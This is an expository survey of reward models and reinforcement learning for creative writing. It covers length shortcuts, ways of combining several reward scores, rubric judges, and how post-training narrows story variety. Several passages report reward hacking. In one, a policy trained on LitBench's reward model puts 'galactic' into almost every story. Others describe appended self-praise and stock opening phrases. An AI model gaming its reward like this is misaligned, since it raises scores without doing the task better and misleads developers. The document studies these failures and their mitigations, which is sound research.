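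Disagreement between readers also limits how high a score can go. Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A in every pair, and each label comes from one reader chosen at random. A scorer that always picks A is as good as possible, but it matches only 70% of the labels. Two random readers agree even less often:

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

A reward model can match readers more often than they match each other. If screenwriters are typically split 70 to 30, a score of 68.3% is close to the best possible, but if they are split 90 to 10, there is a lot of room for improvement. The best possible score should be higher on LitBench than on a test with one reader per label, because each vote count pools many readers. For the same reason, the 78% on LitBench isn't directly comparable with the 56.4% in the online study, which counts individual workers' choices.

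The tests also leave out close calls. LitBench excludes narrow wins, and StoryRMB excludes human stories that annotators weren't sure about. During GRPO training, many stories in a group will be almost equally good, so a reward model is probably less accurate in training than in any of these tests.

### Length and other shortcuts

A reward model can score well by relying on something that usually accompanies good writing. Length is the best-known example, and *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examined its role in RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still lists exploiting style, especially length, as the most common form.

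Before Fein and colleagues corrected for length, the longer story won in 65% of LitBench pairs, so a program that always chose the longer story would have been right 65% of the time. They grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which lowers that program's accuracy to 50%. A small reward model trained without this correction levelled off at 70% accuracy on the balanced test, but it gave the longer story a higher score in most pairs. It could reach 70% by being right in 90% of the pairs where the longer story had won and 50% of the pairs where the shorter one had.

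Readers may have good reasons to like longer stories, which have more room for characters and plot, but a policy can add length much more easily than a good plot. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a creative-writing policy trained with a reward model that outputs a single number wrote answers 50% longer than those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Almost half of the extra length was explanations and praise of its own work, which the policy had learned to add after the text. A policy trained with a generative reward model that compares answers in pairs wrote answers only 3% longer, with less self-praise.

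Removing length as a cue makes the task much harder. Ying and colleagues excluded pairs with large differences in length, and texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Reward models that output a number then averaged 52.7%, and untrained judges 53.9%. These averages are not very reliable. The study tested only four such reward models, one of them built for mathematics. Two have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The pairs include advertisements and product reviews as well as fiction.

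A scorer that ignores length can cause the opposite problem by rewarding stories that are shorter than requested. *POLARIS* (2026) tested models on prompts that asked for stories of up to 12,000 words and found that some, such as Gemma 4 31B, kept their quality scores up only by falling further and further short of the requested length. It therefore adjusted the scores for length.

Other shortcuts are harder to correct because nobody anticipates them. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), the policy sometimes began with stock phrases such as "Early morning" because the reward model reliably scored them highly. The reward model also slightly favoured sophisticated-sounding words. StoryReward may have a shortcut too. The stories it picks vary more in sentence length than the benchmark's preferred stories do, and *StoryAlign* suggests that StoryReward treats this variation, which is typical of human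 writing, as a sign of quality.

### A policy that exploited LitBench's reward model

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*) trained Qwen 3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on scores from LitBench's 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model. They ran 200 steps of a variant of GRPO on LitBench's prompts, with 16 stories per prompt.

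The reward kept rising, but the stories' score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. Baldo and colleagues tested the policy on 971 prompts it hadn't trained on, and by the end almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts also rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

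Each of these space stories may be fine on its own. The forum's readers may like science fiction, in which case the reward model learned a real pattern in their votes, but the reward doesn't account for repetition across prompts.

The researchers then repeated the training with penalties. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 of the policy's recent stories and looked for repeated patterns that seemed to raise the reward model's scores. A third model checked every new story for these patterns and took half a point off its reward for each one it found. Late in training, this policy's stories averaged 10.93 on the reward model, compared with 12.19 for the policy trained without penalties. By the Bradley-Terry formula, readers should therefore prefer the unpenalised story about 78% of the time. But the penalised policy scored higher on the benchmark, with 60.8 compared with 56.0.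 Because a language model grades this benchmark, it isn't known which stories readers would prefer.

Correcting the reward model's known errors may not stop a policy from exploiting it. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the patterns the policy had exploited. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and a policy trained on the new version exploited mostly different patterns.

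## Training on several rated properties at once

Most of the training runs described so far used one score, whether for suspense, imagery or overall preference, and a single score does little to stop other qualities from getting worse. Developers can instead score several properties and reward them all. But PPO and GRPO need one number per story, so developers have to combine the scores, and how they do this affects which stories the model learns to write.

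### Weighted sums and minimums

The usual choice is a weighted sum. For two properties it is

w · coherence + (1 − w) · surprise,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues took this approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), with separate rewards for the relevance, factual accuracy and completeness of long-form answers.

A weighted sum can't pick out every kind of good story. Suppose a policy writes three stories for the same prompt.

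| Story | Coherence | Surprise | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The balanced story, B, never ranks first. A's sum is 0.3 + 0.6w and C's is 0.9 − 0.6w, so at least one of them is always 0.6 or higher, while B's stays at 0.55. On a graph of coherence against surprise, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and no point below that line can rank first, whatever the weights. A balanced story would need to score above 0.6 on both properties to rank first.

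GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. With equal weights, the advantages are 0.71 for A, −1.41 for B and 0.71 for C, so training strongly discourages B even though its reward is only 0.05 lower. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the signs reverse and B gets +1.41.

Average ratings can hide weaknesses in individual stories. A policy that writes stories like A half the time and stories like C the other half averages 0.6 on both properties. It appears to be better than a policy that always writes stories like B, but each of its stories is weak on one property. To detect this, researchers have to combine each story's scores before averaging across stories.

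Rewarding only the lowest score gives no credit for improving anything else, so a story with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets no more reward than one with 0.3 and 0.3. The scores also need to be on comparable scales. If the surprise model rarely gives more than 0.4, surprise will nearly always be the lowest score and coherence will hardly count. A single rating that is too low by chance can also determine the whole reward. If three scores should all be 0.6 but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest will average about 0.52. Multiplying the scores is a compromise. It gives 0.27, 0.30 and 0.27 for the three stories, so B gets the highest reward, but improving either property still raises the reward.

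How the ratings are combined matters only if the properties conflict in the stories a policy writes. Existing stories that readers rate highly on one property mostly get high ratings on the others too, and when one story is best on every property, any sensible way of combining the ratings will rank it first.

### Putting scores on one scale

The weights reflect each score's influence only if the scores vary by similar amounts. If the writing scores in a group range from −2 to 2 and the length scores from 0.9 to 1, length has almost no influence when the two are weighted equally. *LongWriter-Zero* therefore normalises each score within its group before averaging.

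The researchers trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese requests that called for long answers. They used no KL penalty and three rewards:

- length: the full reward if the text falls within a range that another language model predicted for the request, and less the further it falls outside
- format: one section of planning followed by one of finished text, with a penalty for repetition
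- writing: the score from a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs that people had labelled

The repetition penalty is there because a policy can reach the required length by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again. The researchers calculate the advantages separately for each of the three rewards, then average them.

This gives every reward the same spread in every group, even when the differences behind it are trivial. Suppose four stories have writing scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4 and length rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The writing advantages are −0.58 for the first three stories and 1.73 for the fourth. The length advantages are the same numbers with opposite signs, so the two cancel. If the format scores are also equal, this group has no effect on training. By the Bradley-Terry formula, readers would choose the fourth story over any of the others 98% of the time, and its only fault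 is being 2% shorter than the bottom of the range.

The writing and length scores both rose during training. To track progress, the researchers compared the policy's texts with those of six other models on 100 writing requests and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins. The policy's rating rose from 200 to over 600. It reached about 1,200 when the model planned before writing, and about 1,400 when the model had also had extra pretraining, mostly on books, reports and papers. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters judged these comparisons. The writing reward model is built on the same model, so the two may share preferences that readers don't have. The researchers acknowledge that the writing reward doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy. The texts could have become less accurate without lowering any of the three rewards.

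An independent test was much less favourable. *POLARIS* tested the finished model on 180 story prompts that asked for 1,000 to 12,000 words. For requests of up to 4,000 words, the model wrote about three times as much as requested, with heavy repetition. It did this even though its training had rewarded appropriate length and penalised repetition. GPT-5.4 gave its stories an average of −27.1 for quality, on a scale where human stories averaged 68.7 and a general model less than a third the size of the tested one got 18.5.

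How badly the model does depends heavily on the test, however. In the *POLARIS* evaluation, it scored 4.6 out of 10 on the English literature prompts in WritingBench, a benchmark that language models grade. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 82.9 out of 100 for it on WritingBench.

### Averaging scores of unequal accuracy

A plain average treats every score as equally trustworthy. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to write feedback on stories, rather than stories, using an average of three rewards. The rewards are for priority (the feedback identifies the story's biggest problem), specificity (it fits this story and no other), and actionability (following it would improve the story).

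Each property had its own reward model, trained on 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated. The models' scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. The policy therefore has the most room to exploit errors in the priority score, which still makes up a third of the reward.

The less accurate scores probably also count for less than a third of the average in practice. A model that can't separate good feedback from bad tends to give everything a middling score, so its scores vary little. Stahl and colleagues' published error figures imply standard deviations of roughly 0.30 for the specificity scores and 0.20 for each of the other two. Since they didn't normalise the scores separately, differences in specificity would affect the average most. These figures come from varied feedback written by eight language models, and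 the spread could differ among eight responses to one story.

Stahl and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both human and LLM judges preferred these models' feedback to that of strong baselines, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and actionable suggestions contributed most to this preference.

They left out a fourth property that people had rated, whether the feedback gives praise where it is due, because they could assess it on only one of their three story collections. Since the reward does not encourage the policy to praise what works, this property would be the most likely to get worse.

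### Penalties for breaking instructions

Some properties are requirements, such as a word limit or the first letter of a slogan, and a text that misses one fails however well it is written. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a writing score with a pass-or-fail check. The writing score comes from a Bradley-Terry model trained on 200,000 pairs in which people chose the better text. For the check, a version of Qwen 2.5 writes a checklist based on the request, and a text passes only if it meets every item.

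Averaging the writing score with the pass-or-fail result doesn't always discourage failures. In the example below, writing scores run from 0 to 1 and a pass counts as 1.

| Text | Writing score | Passes | Average of the two | After the RLMR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | 0.45 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | No | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| D | 0.4 | No | 0.20 | −1.2 |
| Group mean | 0.6 | | 0.43 | −0.6 |

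With the average, text A ends up slightly above the group mean, so GRPO makes it more likely even though it broke the instructions. Liao and colleagues instead subtract a penalty δ from every text that fails, and they recalculate it for each group:

δ = (n · m + n · γ − Σr) / (n − k).

Here n is the number of texts, k is the number that fail, m is the highest writing score among the failures, Σr is the sum of all the writing scores, and γ is how far below the mean every failure must fall, at minimum. If γ is 0.1, the penalty in this example is (3.6 + 0.4 − 2.4) / 1 = 1.6. Text A drops to −0.7, which is 0.1 below the new mean, and only B gets a positive advantage.

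The method can reward bad writing. Training favors texts that score above their group's mean, so if only one text in a group passes, training makes that text more likely, however bad it is. Text B would still get a positive advantage if its writing score were 0.1. Liao and colleagues avoid some useless comparisons by discarding groups in which every text fails, or in which all the scores are very high or very low.

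They trained on 8,739 requests for many kinds of creative writing and compared several rewards on the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

| Training | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Instruction check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
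| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The first two benchmarks measure writing quality, as judged by language models, and the last two measure how well the model follows instructions. The WriteEval column shows how often Claude 4 Opus preferred the policy's text to a reference text that experts chose from the outputs of six strong models.

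Training on either reward alone worsened the property that reward left out. Training for writing quality lowered the ComplexBench score by more than 6 points, and training on the instruction check reduced both measures of writing quality. The 3-point drop on IFEval is weaker evidence because that benchmark has only about 500 prompts. Liao and colleagues report the writing-only model's WritingBench score as 7.05 in their table and 6.35 in their text, but both are above the starting score.

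Combining the rewards removed most but not all of the conflict. RLMR beat the untrained model on all four benchmarks but scored about 5 points below the check-only model on ComplexBench. The new penalty also may not account for all of the improvement over the fixed average. On WritingBench, RLMR without the discarding step scored only 0.21 points more than the fixed average, and discarding groups added another 0.59. On ComplexBench, the penalty accounted for more of the improvement.

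Experts also compared texts in pairs and preferred RLMR's 72.75% of the time. This supports the overall ranking, though the model-judged benchmarks show most clearly what each reward made worse. The texts include slogans and commercial copy, so the results may not hold for coherence and surprise in stories.

### A rubric of strengths and faults

A rubric can turn many properties into one reward without training a separate model for each. *POLARIS* used Gemini 3 Flash as an LLM judge to score stories on 16 properties during training. The story's basic score is

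strengths − faults + bonus − extra penalty.

Six strengths, such as voice, character depth and narrative arc, can earn a story up to 100 points in total. Ten faults, such as incoherence, generic language and predictability, can subtract up to 151. The bonus and the extra penalty cover anything else the judge notices, up to 8 points each. The score is a weighted sum, with each property's maximum points as its weight. Faults count for more than strengths, so without the bonus and extra penalty, a story with every strength and every fault gets −51, which is lower than the 0 for a story with none of them.

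One of the ten faults is overwrought language, which the researchers added after they saw that models trained towards the strengths had begun to write purple prose. They could correct this because they had read the stories, but rubric scores alone would not have shown a fault that wasn't on the list.

The researchers handled length separately. A shorter story gives the judge fewer sentences to find fault with, so its score tends to be too high. To correct for this, they multiplied each story's reward by the square root of the ratio of its length to the target length, so a story half the target length keeps about 71% of its reward. They also subtracted a penalty if the length was far from the target. They kept the effect of length mild because a dominant length penalty often made training unstable.

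Another problem is that the policy's stories for a prompt may come to score about the same, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. The researchers therefore added a human-written story from a published anthology to each group of five model-written ones. The human story's advantage is

α · (human story's reward − mean of the five) / (standard deviation of the five),

where α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. If the model's stories average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the human story gets 0.65, its advantage is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Training then makes the human text more likely, much as it would one of the policy's own better stories.

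The researchers applied this method to Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, using 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words. GPT-5.4 then scored stories for 180 new prompts on the same rubric. The average rose from 18.5 to 52.1. Without the human stories it rose to 49.7, so the rubric accounts for most of the gain. The human stories helped more on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, where they raised the score from 37.7 to 44.1. However, the researchers trained each version only once.

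Two people who didn't know which model had written what rated 60 texts for 20 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model beat its starting point 67.5% of the time (95% interval: 55% to 80%). It beat a version of Qwen 3.5 three times its size 51.2% of the time, which is effectively a draw. The ratings are only partly about stories, because many of the prompts came from a benchmark of general long-form writing, and one asked for the background section of a research project on supermarket software.

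The clearest loss was in length. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the starting model wrote 88% of the words requested and the trained model 72%. But on requests of up to 4,000 words, the trained model came closer to the requested length than the starting model did.

The evidence on coherence is mixed. GPT-5.4 found fewer coherence problems in the trained model's stories than in the starting model's at every length, but the two human raters repeatedly complained of contradictory details, confusing transitions and strained language. Their comments don't show that training made these faults worse, but they do show that obvious problems remained after a large rise in the rubric score. The language hardly improved. On a second rubric, where 20 is the worst possible score, forced poetry and metaphor fell only from 17.4 to 16.3 and purple prose from 15.5 to 14.5, while amateurishness fell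 from 11.6 to 5.3.

### How one weight can change the ranking

A single weight can greatly affect scores on that second rubric, EQ-Bench Longform. It has 12 properties, one of which is forced poetry. The standard formula gives stories with a lot of forced poetry a low mark for that property, then counts the mark five times. *POLARIS* compares this formula with a plain average for several models, including a version of Qwen 3.5 that the researchers fine-tuned directly on the anthology stories. That model's stories were far too long and very poor, but they contained almost no forced poetry.

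| Score | Before training | Fine-tuned on stories | *POLARIS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six strengths (out of 120) | 61.1 | 15.4 | 78.8 |
| Forced poetry (20 is worst) | 17.4 | 1.4 | 16.3 |
| Total with the standard weights | 32.2 | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Total with equal weights | 42.6 | 26.0 | 59.8 |

With the standard weights, the fine-tuned model scores well above the model it started from and just below *POLARIS*. Calculated from the average scores, the forced poetry score makes up about two thirds of the fine-tuned model's total but only about 3% of the starting model's. With equal weights, the fine-tuned model falls to last place. The mistake was harmless here because the researchers noticed it in an evaluation. If they had used the standard formula as a reward, a policy could have earned a good score with plain text that had no plot, characters or coherence.

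### One verdict instead of several scores

Developers can also avoid choosing weights by asking an LLM judge which of two texts is better overall. In Lei and colleagues' method, the policy's text earns 1 for beating a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. When the policy wins, a stronger reference replaces the one it beat. LLM judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, so the judge always reads the policy's text second, which makes it harder for the policy to win. Lei and colleagues report an agreement of 0.75 between their judge and human judges.

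The verdict still involves trade-offs between properties. If a text has better style than the reference but a less coherent plot, the verdict depends on how much weight the judge gives each, which the reward doesn't record. If developers see coherence falling, they can increase its weight only by changing the judge's instructions.

The method improved most scores on three writing benchmarks, all graded by language models. Training a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters using GRPO raised its score on WritingBench from 83.7 to 86.3 and on a creative-writing benchmark from 70.2 to 75.4, but lowered its score on LongBench-Write from 92.6 to 91.8. Training with PPO raised all three scores. The drop on LongBench-Write is small and occurred with only one of the two algorithms, so it could easily be chance. These total scores also don't show how any individual property changed.

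### Judging a story by its lowest score

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) judges stories of only five sentences by the lowest of three scores. The model receives a complete story with one early event changed and has to write a new ending that fits. In one story, Kimmy is on a trip to Paris, and the changed event is that her plane crashes and kills everyone on board.

The three scores run from 1 to 3:

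- logic: nothing in the story contradicts anything else
- connection: every event has a causal or contextual link to the rest
- completeness: the new version has all the key stages of the original plot

Liu and colleagues argue that failing on any of these makes a story undesirable, so its quality is its lowest score. One model they had fine-tuned on human endings kept the original ending, so Kimmy visits museums and goes shopping in Paris after her death. That story scored 1 for logic, 1 for connection and 3 for completeness, which makes its quality 1, although its average is 1.67.

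They also measured narrativity, or how closely a text follows the structure of a narrative. They based it on the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's five stages of plot: a stable situation, a disruption, someone's recognition of the disruption, an attempt to deal with it, and a new stable situation. A story with no disruption scores 1, and one with four or more stages scores the maximum of 5.

The researchers evaluated stories by the lowest of their three scores, but trained the models with GRPO on two other rewards. One was narrativity, scored by the LLM judge Selene. The other was an overall score from the judge Prometheus, whose prompt used the same criteria as the three scores. This second reward is closer to rewarding the lowest score. A third judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the results on 1,871 new stories. On an earlier set of 200 stories, its scores had correlated with human ratings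 about as well as one person's ratings did with other people's.

| Model and training | Logic | Connection | Completeness | Lowest of the three | Narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human endings | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.81 | 4.72 |
| Llama, untrained | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.08 | 4.35 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on human endings | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.93 | 2.26 | 4.69 |
| Llama, overall reward | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
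| Llama, narrativity reward | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 | 4.73 |
| Qwen, untrained | 2.43 | 2.13 | 2.76 | 1.94 | 4.55 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on human endings | 2.40 | 2.53 | 2.93 | 2.32 | 4.69 |
| Qwen, overall reward | 2.72 | 2.34 | 2.57 | 2.02 | 4.36 |
| Qwen, narrativity reward | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.71 | 2.52 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on human endings made both models' stories more complete, but Llama's became much less logical, as the Paris example suggests. The overall reward improved every rated property for Llama. For Qwen, it raised logic and connection but lowered completeness and narrativity. The narrativity reward gave the best result on the lowest score for both models and a third, Olmo, though Qwen's completeness fell slightly.

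A variation on the overall reward, in which Prometheus scored stories from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 3, produced a much clearer trade-off. Llama's scores rose to 2.92 for logic and 2.94 for connection, both slightly above those of the human endings, but its completeness score fell from 2.53 to 2.06. The average of the three scores rose from 2.55 to 2.64, even though the average of each story's lowest score fell from 2.08 to 2.02.

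Rewarding narrativity can make a particular story less logical, even though logic rose on average. In one story, a crash kills everyone, which leaves nobody to recognise the disruption or deal with it. Two of the models trained for narrativity avoided this problem by letting Kimmy survive. In one version she clings to the debris, comes home and changes her life. Both endings got 5 for narrativity and 1 for logic. The main part of the paper presents a perfectly logical ending about finding the wreckage as the work of the Llama model trained for narrativity, but the appendix attributes it to the model trained on the overall reward.

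The only human test of the trained models used 50 of these prompts. One of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which ending, preferred Llama trained for narrativity to Llama fine-tuned on human endings 72% of the time (95% interval about 58% to 83%). On these prompts, the preferred model had a higher average for the lowest score (2.48 against 2.22) but lower narrativity (4.58 against 4.82). On all 1,871 stories, its narrativity was slightly higher than the other model's, though not significantly. Because the narrativity gap didn't hold on the full set and the only reader was an author, the test is only weak evidence that the reader cared more about avoiding a serious fault than about narrative structure.

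The results also depended heavily on which judge supplied the reward. Liu and colleagues trained Llama with each combination of judge and reward. Before training, it averaged 2.08 on the lowest score.

| Reward | Selene as judge | Prometheus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Narrativity | 2.55 | 2.06 |
| Overall | 1.76 | 2.40 |

Each reward helped when one judge gave the scores but not when the other did. Training on Prometheus's narrativity scores lowered narrativity itself, from 4.35 to 4.22 according to Gemini. Training on Selene's overall scores lowered logic from 2.74 to 1.82. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between rewards in the main results, so the comparison of the two rewards partly reflects which judge gave the scores.

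## Variety in stories before and after preference training

In most of the tests described so far, readers or language models judged stories one or two at a time, which can't show whether a model keeps writing the same story. To measure how training affects variety, researchers need many stories from one model at successive stages of its training. Most companies release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, also publishes the intermediate versions of its Olmo models and their training data. Three studies from 2026 use them.

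### Summaries before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison used summarisation and instruction-following tasks rather than stories. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with models that also had RLHF. RLHF helped the models handle kinds of input they hadn't trained on, but made their outputs less varied. The researchers had each model write several summaries of the same text, then compared the summaries for wording, for meaning and for whether one implied or contradicted another. Summaries of the same text were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT alone. On some measures, summaries of different texts were more alike too.

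Summaries of the same text should be similar, so this result gives little idea of how much variety stories would lose. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### One model continues other people's stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave models the first part of a story by a human author and had them write the rest. They used three collections:

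- 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019
- 230 stories from Tell Me a Story, a collection by 28 writers who worked from prompts in workshops
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish

The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model then wrote five continuations from each cut. The versions were the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the finished model. The finished model had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which mainly rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The author's own ending served as the human comparison.

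The first measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics. The researchers used an embedding model to calculate the distance in meaning between each sentence and the next, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is zero if all the distances are equal, and high if the story stays on one subject and then jumps to another. In the *New Yorker* endings, the mean was 1.133 and the standard deviation 0.117, which gives about 0.10.

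For the second measure, a classifier labelled each sentence with one of 27 emotions or "neutral", and the researchers counted the sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. For the third, they used an embedding model whose output depends mainly on style, not content. They averaged its output over each continuation, measured how much the averages varied between continuations, and divided the result by the same figure for the human endings.

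The results for *The New Yorker* are below.

| Version | Unevenness of topic shifts | Conflict, surprise or curiosity | Neutral sentences | Style variance (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human endings | 0.105 | 41.0% | 28.7% | 1.00 |
| Base | 0.096 | 79.2% | 13.2% | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.089 | 36.6% | 35.0% | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.081 | 22.0% | 43.1% | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.081 | 20.7% | 45.1% | 0.52 |

Only the last column measures how much the texts differ from one another. The other columns describe features within a typical continuation.

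SFT and DPO reduced the unevenness of topic shifts by about the same amount, and RLVR had no further effect. The finished model's average distance between sentences (1.167) is slightly larger than the human authors', but its distances vary less. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, unevenness fell by 0.023 for the human authors and by only 0.005 for the finished model, so it depends on sentence order in the human texts but mostly not in the model's. In one example they chose, a human writer jumps without warning from a night in a pub to election day. Given the same opening, the model stays in the pub while the characters discuss their plans.

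Training also made the continuations more similar in how uneven they were. The middle 90% of human endings range from 0.063 to 0.162, and the base model's range is much wider (0.027 to 0.188). SFT narrowed it to about the human width (0.052 to 0.146), and DPO then cut it by about half (0.056 to 0.108).

On emotion, the SFT model comes closest to the human authors, and after DPO the model falls well below them. Li and colleagues claim that the finished model is farther from the human level than the base model was, in the opposite direction. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. For conflict, the model went from 27 percentage points above the human level to 12 points below it, so it ended up closer.

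The base model is an odd starting point for the comparison. Its continuations averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings. The researchers sampled every version at a high temperature, 1.2, and a base model may easily become incoherent at that setting. Some of its large style variance may therefore come from text that was no longer a story. Having so few sentences in each continuation also inflates the variance. When the researchers based every continuation's style on the same number of sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level.

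### An instruction can narrow style without any training

Of the total drop in the style column from 6.03 to 0.52, 94% came between the base model and the SFT model, before preference training began. SFT may not have caused all of that drop, because the prompt changed at the same step. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions were also told to continue it in the same tone, style and voice, and to aim for a certain length.

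Li and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the base model the same instruction, as ordinary text. They recalculated all the figures on matched sets of stories, so the numbers below differ from those above.

| Collection | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
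| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone accounts for 88% of the drop in variance from 3.02 to 0.37. After that, SFT and DPO each lowered the variance by 0.18. These figures suggest that SFT and DPO reduced variety of style by similar amounts in this collection, and they don't show that SFT was responsible for most of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT model received the instruction in a chat format and the base model didn't.

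In the other two collections, the instruction made little difference, and the base model's style was already no more varied than the human authors'. DPO lowered the variance in style in all three collections. SFT lowered it in two and raised it in the other, which had only 100 stories. The topic measure is less sensitive to the prompt. With the instruction, the base model's value for *The New Yorker* rose slightly, from 0.093 to 0.100, so the prompt can't explain why later versions scored lower.

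The finished model also adapts less to the story it is continuing. The researchers compared the styles of the three collections using a distance that is zero when two sets of sentences have the same mix of styles. The distance between human endings from different collections reached 0.61, while the distance between the finished model's continuations never exceeded 0.01, even though the model was told to keep the original style. Post-training moved the model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories further from the human endings, from a distance of 0.25 for the base model to 0.52 for the finished one, but moved its continuations of workshop stories closer, from 0.09 to 0.02.

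To see whether this happens with other models, Li and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 on three collections, making nine comparisons. In all nine, the finished versions had more even topic shifts and fewer sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity, although some of the differences were tiny. Style variance fell in only five. It rose in all three collections for Llama, and on the workshop stories the finished Llama reached 1.35 times the human level. All three base models had less than half the human variance on *The New Yorker*, so Olmo's figure of 6.03 looks exceptional.

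Nobody asked readers about these continuations. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about quality. It isn't known whether readers would notice or mind a fall in unevenness from 0.105 to 0.081.

### Many stories for one prompt

The style variances above are measured across different openings, and they compare endings by many human authors with continuations by one model. Variance among the five continuations a model wrote from the same cut allows a comparison of the models alone. With the base model's variance set at 1, the SFT model's is 0.83, the DPO model's 0.37 and the finished model's 0.43. By this measure, DPO caused most of the loss of diversity within a prompt.

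A second team reached a different answer. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including writing stories from short prompts. Each version wrote 16 stories for each of 500 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used embeddings to measure the distance in meaning between the two stories in each of the 120 possible pairs, then averaged the results. An average of 0 means all the stories are the same.

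They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many different stories the 16 amount to. It is

exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 table of similarities between the stories, after dividing the table by 16. Suppose a model wrote eight copies of one story and eight of another that had nothing in common with the first. Two of the eigenvalues would be 0.5 and the rest zero, so the score would be exp(0.69), or 2.

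The models followed three training routes:

- Think: SFT on about 2.3 million answers, with reasoning, from two language models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning
- Instruct: a second round of SFT, starting from the Think SFT model, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources and without the reasoning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning
- RL-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, in six versions with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture

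For the story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini also compared each version's stories with the base model's.

| Version | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
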